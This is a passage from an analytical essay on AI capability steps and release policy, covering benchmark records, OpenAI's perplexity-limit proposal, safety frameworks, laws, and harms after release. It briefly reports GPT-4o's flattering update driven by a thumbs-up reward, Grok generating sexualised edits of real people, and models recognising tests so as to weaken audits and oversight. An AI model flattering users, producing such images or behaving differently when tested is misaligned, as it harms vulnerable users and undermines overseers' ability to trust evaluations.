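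Of the rules Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, this limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. A company that stays below the limit does so because it wants to keep the option of stopping, which society also values, so the regulator doesn't need to push it forward. Regulators also have no reason to abandon the rule later. The result still holds if time allows people to reduce the danger as well as learn about it. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't calculate where the limit should be, and their proof assumes that a regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit.

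### What researchers would need to measure

To use any of these models for a real decision, researchers would need estimates of several quantities:

- **The size of a step in terms of harm.** Perplexity alone won't do. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports Pachocki's warning that, as models approach the best possible score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The measure also misses gains from letting a model reason at length before it answers.
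- **How harm grows as the gap widens.** Losses from fraud, break-ins and other misuse would have to be tracked separately, since small steps may reduce some of them and not others.
- **How fast defences catch up, and when they start.** The time from a model's release to the date when most users have installed a patch is one possible measure for software. Researchers would also have to find out how much people prepare before a release, and how much of that preparation reaches those outside the chosen group of defenders.
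- **The risk that comes with every release, however small.** Records of leaks, failed safeguards and withdrawn updates could show whether smaller steps really have fewer accidents.
- **How often a weaker model gives warning of a stronger one's dangers.** Developers could write down what they expect from the next model before training it, and then publish how often they were wrong.

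## How large the steps have been, and the limits proposed on them

Researchers can measure how much better each model does on tests, but nobody has measured the harm caused by a capability step. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

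### Seventeen records since GPT-4

GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 points in March 2023 and held it for almost a year. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models broke the record in turn, according to a September 2026 table from Epoch AI. The last of them, Claude Fable 5, reached 162.5. The median rise from one record to the next was 2.0 points, the mean was 2.1 and the largest was 6.6.

| Period | New records | Average rise | Largest rise | Model with the largest rise |
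|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2024 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September to December 2024 | 2 | 6.3 | 6.6 | o1-mini |
| March to December 2025 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February to June 2026 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro |

The two big steps came from o1-mini and o1, part of OpenAI's first generation of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Together, the two steps account for about a third of the whole rise.

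Later steps were again small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

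The steps are small but come quickly. The median record holder stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At two points a step, that is about 15 points a year. Epoch AI calculates a similar rate of 14 points a year for the period since reasoning models appeared, against 6 for models without such training. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A regulator that needs a year to respond to a new model therefore falls about 14 points behind, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

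### What the index leaves out

Many of these steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each model's 90% confidence interval is about six points wide, so the true order could easily be the reverse. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points in the September table and 154.0 in another edition, a difference of almost half a typical step.

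Someone who uses only one company's models can see larger steps than the industry record suggests. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by 2.8 points, but the model scored 7.2 points higher than Google's previous best. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks after its V3 model. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, one of the largest steps in the table, and the release was irreversible because nobody can recall the weights.

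A single number also combines abilities that matter for different harms. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The same rise in the index can also mean different gains in test scores. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that relates the index to the expected score, and where the curve is steep, a small rise in the index brings a large gain on the test. If someone built a benchmark for breaking into company networks and its curve were steep, a two-point rise might turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

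The most serious omission is models that companies never release. In late 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but had used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Bloomberg had reported only that the model was behind schedule. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains why the claim is plausible. Anthropic charged five times as much for output from its previous Opus model as for output from Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of the ability to a cheaper one. The improved Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 4.3 points more than the June version. If SemiAnalysis was right, the public got some of the large model's ability through Sonnet but could not see how much better the large model was. Public models can therefore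 improve in small steps even when a company's internal models are far ahead of them.

### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki published the perplexity scores of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed perplexity as a common measure for the industry. The scores gave outsiders a partial view of OpenAI's internal progress.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers score it on text it did not see in training, using the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely options.

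OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed sample of its own computer code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The first and last columns of the table come from OpenAI and a summary in The Free Press Journal. The middle columns are calculated from the formula, using natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared at about that level |
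|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects something important |

Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After a further fall of half that size, from 0.80 to 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. Equal falls in log-perplexity are therefore unlikely to bring equal increases in danger.

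One possible explanation is that small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task in 22% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. A user may experience this near tripling of the success rate as a new ability.

Forecasters had argued about this long before OpenAI published its figures. On a standard test of text prediction, GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend in 2020, and some forecasters considered this a modest surprise. Others replied that nobody looking at the trend had foreseen what GPT-3 could do, such as learning a task from a few examples, and that nobody could say at what score a model would be able to break into computers. Defenders of trend lines answered that many abilities improve smoothly as prediction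 improves, including a chatbot's ability to give replies that people rate as sensible. They also complained that the other side would not name a sudden ability in advance, so nobody could test its view.

Pachocki's account supports the pessimists on the question that matters for safety, because OpenAI had years of private data on this curve and still did not know which abilities would appear where. The curve can still help predict scores, though. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final score from much smaller training runs. A developer can therefore often tell beforehand whether a planned model will cross a given threshold, even if it cannot tell which abilities the model will have past that point.

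### Objections to perplexity as a measure

Perplexity does not measure anything that developers add after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 is 21 points above GPT-4.5. Most of that progress came from reasoning and other later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have detected the largest public steps on record.

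In 2026 the two measures diverged again, but in the opposite direction. Epoch's index kept rising at roughly its earlier pace, while OpenAI's perplexity began to fall steeply. Anyone who relied on only one of the measures would therefore have missed a period of rapid change that the other recorded. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

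Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and the way text is divided can change the score by itself. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so that the values of −ln(p) add up to 100 for each. If one divides the page into 125 tokens and the other into 110, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.91. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though neither model is better. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need a common test text that no company had trained on.

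OpenAI changed how it divides text when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI progress, worries that the way the curve was measured may have produced its shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. If Ord is right, part of the steep fall in 2026 may not be real. OpenAI's claims about new abilities would still hold, because they rest on what the models did, but the score at which each ability appeared would be less certain.

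A more accurate model can have a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that when a new model is more confident than the old one, it gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

Suppose a test has two possible answers to each question. One model is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%, so its log-perplexity is 0.53. Another is right 85% of the time but always gives its chosen answer 99%. Its log-perplexity is higher, at 0.70, because whenever it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 1%. Under a limit on perplexity, this abler but overconfident model would look like the safer one.

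The figures still have some use despite these weaknesses. Mowshowitz suggests starting with how each company's own scores change over time, which avoids most of the problems of comparison. A binding limit based on perplexity would at least need a second measure that captures reasoning, such as tests of what the finished model can do.

### When companies have to test

The first company safety policies used computing power to limit how far a model could advance between tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for methods that achieve more with the same chips. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's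 framework of May 2024 aimed for a sixfold one.

Each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If effective compute grows a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule calls for six tests along the way, Anthropic's for three and Google DeepMind's for two. These rules therefore divide a large step into smaller ones inside the company, regardless of what it releases to the public.

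Limits based on pretraining compute worked less well once progress came from other sources. GPT-5 used less computing power in pretraining than its predecessor, Transformer reports, and still set a record on Epoch's index. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would not have required a new test of GPT-5.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but lengthened the three-month interval, which was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, to six months. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 relies on regular risk reports instead. OpenAI dropped the twofold interval in April 2025. Its framework then covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, including important agents used only by its own staff. This is more sensible than measuring computing power, since it addresses the danger directly, but it is harder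 for outsiders to check. Anyone who knows how much computing power a company has used can tell whether a test is due under the older rule, but only the company can judge what is plausible for a model that nobody else has seen.

### Rules that move with the competition

Both companies also allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might do so if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI included a similar clause in its April 2025 framework, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

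These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk. They are reasonable for a single decision, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A rule that allowed any model scoring no more than 3.5 points above the best one already available would have blocked only two of the 17 record-setting models since GPT-4 (o1-mini and o1). Together, the 17 records raised the top score by 36 points.

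A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For some of its thresholds, OpenAI's 2025 framework compared a model with the tools people had in 2021, however much AI had improved since. But the clause about competitors can still weaken what a company has to do when a model crosses a threshold.

### What the law requires at release and before it

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the European market. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. One duty can begin earlier, since a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ computing operations. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so little of it applies to a model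 that a company uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model when they make it available to others, and the largest developers must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in it. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing these risks that covers internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. They send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Models stay at the top of Epoch's index for a median of seven weeks, so two new record holders could appear between summaries.

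New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law follows California in relying on disclosure, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

None of these laws limits how much more capable a model may be than the last one. If a developer keeps a model in-house while it builds two successors, then releases only the strongest, it makes one report at release instead of three. In California it would still have to assess internal use in the meantime, but the public would see much less.

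### Proposals to limit the steps themselves

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that leading developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with an international body to support the agreement. It did not specify the limit or how to measure improvement. A limit of 7 points a year on Epoch's index would have roughly halved the pace of improvement since late 2024.

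Dario Amodei revived the idea in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Developers would have to coordinate and accept outside evaluators, and governments would eventually have to cooperate too. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and supported giving independent evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. At the end of November, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and oversight, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

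Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would limit the level that models reach, not their yearly progress. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had achieved a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They could then continue to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects current auditing methods to work less well as models get better at recognising tests. He also wants common rules for testing a model, and for having experts challenge the argument that it is safe, before its developer first uses it.

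A limit on pace gives defenders more time at every stage, but developers still eventually reach every dangerous level unless something else stops them. A limit on level stops them at a chosen point, but until then they can move as fast as they like and release models in large steps. If Pachocki's first limit is meant to keep the unknown abilities from appearing before the monitoring is ready, it also has to lie above 0.70, with a margin for error. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date.

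Both proposals restrict development, so a company couldn't comply by keeping its best model internal and continuing development. This is an advantage over rules that apply only at release.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made Pachocki's idea company policy and added a broader one. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models. It also proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level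 idea whose details would matter a great deal.

One missing detail is how to compare AI with people. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, but a person's skill at guessing the next token of OpenAI's code would be a poor measure of their intelligence. The second principle is much closer to being practical for developers, because it compares a model with a fixed threshold.

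OpenAI argues that the standards have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would need a way to verify scores that companies calculate in private, and test data that none of them could study in advance. It would also have to bind Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, or the companies that signed would gradually lose their lead to those that hadn't.

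So far, developers agree mostly on the principle. Altman and Amodei both want to pace the frontier, and Altman argued that discussing perplexity could help developers establish the safety standards they promised in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had accepted the measure. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but it has not named a specific alternative.

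## Whether society absorbs the harms of one release before the next

Smaller or slower steps give people time to prepare, which helps only if they use it. Since 2022, people have used released models to cause several kinds of harm, and the responses show how long preparation takes.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying a harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, a first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Withholding, staged release and built-in safeguards act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, when people can avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects.

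To avoid the use of faked videos of a candidate during an election, for example, a government can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that each account belongs to a human. Once the videos are circulating, publishers can defend voters by attaching a record of origin to genuine footage, and public campaigns can teach people to be suspicious. If the videos mislead voters anyway, the remedy may be an open investigation or, in an extreme case, a new election.

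Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Their definition is broader than Wildavsky's, which meant coping with unexpected damage, because it includes preparing for foreseen harms.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect capabilities to become harder to contain as training gets cheaper, which makes adaptation more necessary. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

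But they acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. Responses stall when too few people know about the risk, when institutions lack money or expertise, or when countries fail to coordinate. AI's part in a harm can also be harder to trace than tobacco's. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend staged release to give society more time.

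### Propaganda and fraud

OpenAI's main fears about GPT-2 in 2019 included fake news and phishing. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) described the fear about propaganda in more detail in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, so that more groups could afford it. They also thought it might become more persuasive, and harder to detect because a campaign would no longer need to repeat the same text.

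People did start using the models this way. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and by the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) it had reported more than 40 networks, which engaged in scams and hacking as well as propaganda. The attempts continue. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts promoting a self-styled "expert community" based in Israel.

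Much of the propaganda seems to have attracted little attention, however. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) examined two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts got little or no visible response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category on a scale of how far such operations spread.

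OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) suggests why. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. The Cornell survey of GPT-2 measured how credible readers found machine-written text, but a propagandist also needs an audience.

This case required no new defence, because social media companies already looked for fake accounts and can suspend one whether a person or a model writes its posts. X appears to have suspended some of the accounts linked to the Chinese campaigns without OpenAI's help. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for placing defences where the harm occurs.

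OpenAI sees mainly what people do with its own models, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. One user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. View counts also can't show whether years of such posts change opinions.

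Scammers have had more success. In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed them on to human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thought the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but this estimate relied on what the scammers had written.

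In the United States, people reported 22,364 internet crimes involving AI to the FBI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. The true share may be much higher, since victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% didn't know they were being scammed. Even a perfect count would not show how much AI added to the losses, because criminals would have stolen some of this money without it.

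Adaptation to AI-assisted fraud has been slow. The FBI's report on 2025, published more than three years after ChatGPT's release, was the first with a section on AI. Companies can check a suspicious email asking for a payment by telephoning the supposed sender, but this defence has weakened because criminals now follow up such emails with calls in a cloned voice. SecureWorld warns that calling back a known number, or recognising a voice, is no longer a reliable check. This counts against the claim that clumsy early scams prepare people for better ones, because the habit of checking emails by voice can make a fake voice more convincing.

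Older people bear much of the cost of internet crime. Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than the year before, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Criminals also return to the same victims. Another operation in OpenAI's February report, also very likely based in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms and offered, for an upfront fee, to recover money people had lost to fraud.

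### Sexual images of real people and children

Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. Anyone with a suitable computer could then run it without filters and train it further on photographs of a particular person. Making convincing fake sexual images had previously taken skill. Bernardi and colleagues list non-consensual sexual images and AI-made child abuse images among the harms that open weights have already caused.

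The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, a rise of more than 26,000%, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Many of the videos showed recognisable real children.

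Counts of still images then rose too. The IWF's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is almost three times as many per month. These counts depend on how many analysts are looking and where, so they don't measure how much material exists. But they don't suggest that society has brought the problem under control.

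Lawmakers took years to respond. The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, 33 months after the release of Stable Diffusion. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them until May 2026 to comply. The European Union's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

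The American act mostly fits the framework's categories of avoidance, through criminal penalties, and remedy, through removal. The European ban and a British law apply to the tools themselves. The British law makes it illegal to adapt a model to create child abuse images or to distribute such a model. After several years of open image models, legislators were moving away from adapting to the capability and back towards restricting it.

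The Grok episode showed that some companies had learned little from those years. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared almost undressed. Grok posted the results publicly on X. In January, the company limited image editing on X to paying users, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. In February, Reuters journalists could still get such images from Grok.

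xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could change the service within weeks, which nobody could do to copies of Stable Diffusion. But people had been making this kind of image for more than three years. The episode was therefore a repeat of a known harm, and it happened four months before American platforms had to comply with the removal rule.

Girls have borne most of the harm in the IWF's records, and most of the images from early 2026 showed girls and children aged seven to 13. Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. By the end of June 2026, the service had acted on 268 reports involving suspected fakes, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

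The IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency now advise parents not to post pictures of their children publicly. This is avoidance in the framework's sense, but it leaves families to change their behaviour because of a product they may never have used. The IWF also wants companies to test image models and add safeguards before releasing them.

### Flattering and harmful conversations

OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best example of fast learning from release. The company later traced the fault partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to like flattery, which may also explain why the small trial before release had gone well.

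OpenAI also said it had learned from people's use of ChatGPT how many of them asked it for deeply personal advice, and that it would give this use more weight in its safety work. Excessive praise for a cover letter does little damage, but it could do a great deal if the user has decided to stop taking psychiatric medication. Testers who think of a chatbot mainly as an office tool may never try a conversation about that kind of decision.

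The slower harms were harder to correct. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls in September, 16 months after it released GPT-4o. In October it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rare failure could therefore reach many vulnerable people, although the estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of them would have been in distress without it.

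Withdrawing the model itself also proved difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company that controls its servers can technically reverse a release, but the longer people use a model, the more of them object when it is removed. The three-day correction worked partly because hardly anyone had had time to depend on the update.

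### Biology, where nobody wants to learn from the harm

The other cases involve harm that has already happened. A single successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, so developers and governments need to know beforehand whether a model would help an attacker.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved.

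Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would have doubled the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

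The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 came out as the trial was ending, and GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index, although nobody knows how much such a gain helps with laboratory work. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who might benefit more from a model because they can spot its mistakes.

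The trial is an example of what Gans calls lab learning, because researchers learned this without any attacker having to succeed. But a trial with 153 people takes months to run and analyse, and the public may already be using a stronger model by the time the results appear.

### Months of adaptation and weeks between models

Since early 2024, the median record holder on Epoch's index has led for about seven weeks. The table compares that interval with the time each response took.

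| Harm and starting date | Response | Time taken | Seven-week intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing it | 3 days | Less than 1 |
| Sexualised edits by Grok, December 2025 | xAI announces a block on such edits | About 3 weeks | Less than 1 |
| Wide use of GPT-4o, from May 2024 | OpenAI adds parental controls | 16 months | 10 |
| Open image models, August 2022 | US Take It Down Act becomes law | 33 months | 20 |
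| Fraud using chatbots, from November 2022 | FBI publishes its first section on AI | 40 months | 25 |
| Open image models, August 2022 | US platforms have to remove images on request | 45 months | 28 |
| Open image models, August 2022 | EU ban applies | 51 months | 32 |

Only two of these responses, OpenAI's withdrawal of its update and xAI's announcement of a block, took less than seven weeks. In both cases a company was changing its own service, and nobody outside it had to change a habit, a budget or a law. But companies can be slow to change even their own services, and OpenAI took 16 months to add parental controls. Defenders can sometimes repair software in weeks too, especially if they get a model before attackers do.

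Seven weeks is a rough measure, because a new record holder doesn't necessarily make every existing harm worse, and Epoch's index doesn't rate image generators. The relevant interval for each harm is the time until the next release that makes it worse. For sexual images, that release came before the law was ready. Criminals were making realistic videos in large numbers in 2025, before the American removal rule or the European ban applied. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the catch-up rate was too low to close the gap from one step before the next arrived.

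The propaganda case shows that slow lawmaking doesn't always matter. Platforms had defences against fake accounts before the language models arrived, which seem to have limited the damage. Where people had no defence, as with sexual images, early release did not lead them to build one quickly.

### People who never agreed to the experiment

Even when society learns from a release, the people harmed in the meantime did not agree to bear that risk. The volunteers in Hong's trial chose to take part, but a girl whose classmate turns her photograph into a sexual image had no say in the software's release and can't opt out. Medical researchers generally need people's consent before testing a treatment on them, even if the results would help many others. An opponent of early release can ask why AI developers should have more freedom. Opinion polls can't replace consent, but they give some idea of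 what people would accept. In an IWF poll published in March 2026, 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design.

Supporters of release can reply that withholding a model also harms people without their consent. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks questions about viruses, which may stop a terrorist but also hinders students and scientists who are trying to fight disease. If this delays a treatment by a year, some patients die who would have lived. Their deaths count just as much, even though they are harder to identify than the girl in the photograph.

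This reply is strong when the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm, as with knowledge of viruses, or fluent translation, which scammers also use, but it is weak when the developer could have prevented the harm without taking much away from other users. Hardly anyone lost anything of value when xAI restricted Grok's sexualised edits, and OpenAI could have tested for flattery without withholding GPT-4o. In both cases the company could have released the model with an ordinary precaution, so the benefits of release don't justify the harm.

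Compensation could answer part of the objection where release does require a trade-off. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a good enough remedy can leave someone better off than before, for instance if a worker who loses a job to AI receives more than the lost wages. The remedies in these cases have mostly been deleting images and closing accounts, which limits further harm but doesn't repay a fraud victim or make people forget a picture they have seen.

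## What happened when developers held models back

When a developer withholds a model, nobody can observe the harm that a release would have caused. But each case leaves some evidence of how long the developer waited, what it did with the time and what its rivals did meanwhile.

### LaMDA, the first Claude and GPT-4

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, but the public could not use it freely for almost two years. Google was concerned about false, biased and offensive answers. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up.

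Google did some useful work while it held LaMDA back. It trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, gave it a way to look up facts, and from August 2022 let small groups try a few restricted demonstrations. But two of LaMDA's main developers had left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public that September, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November. Google had waited because LaMDA gave false answers, and it hadn't solved that problem when competition led it to hurry out Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of the model. An early advertisement for Bard, in February 2023, included a false claim about a space telescope.

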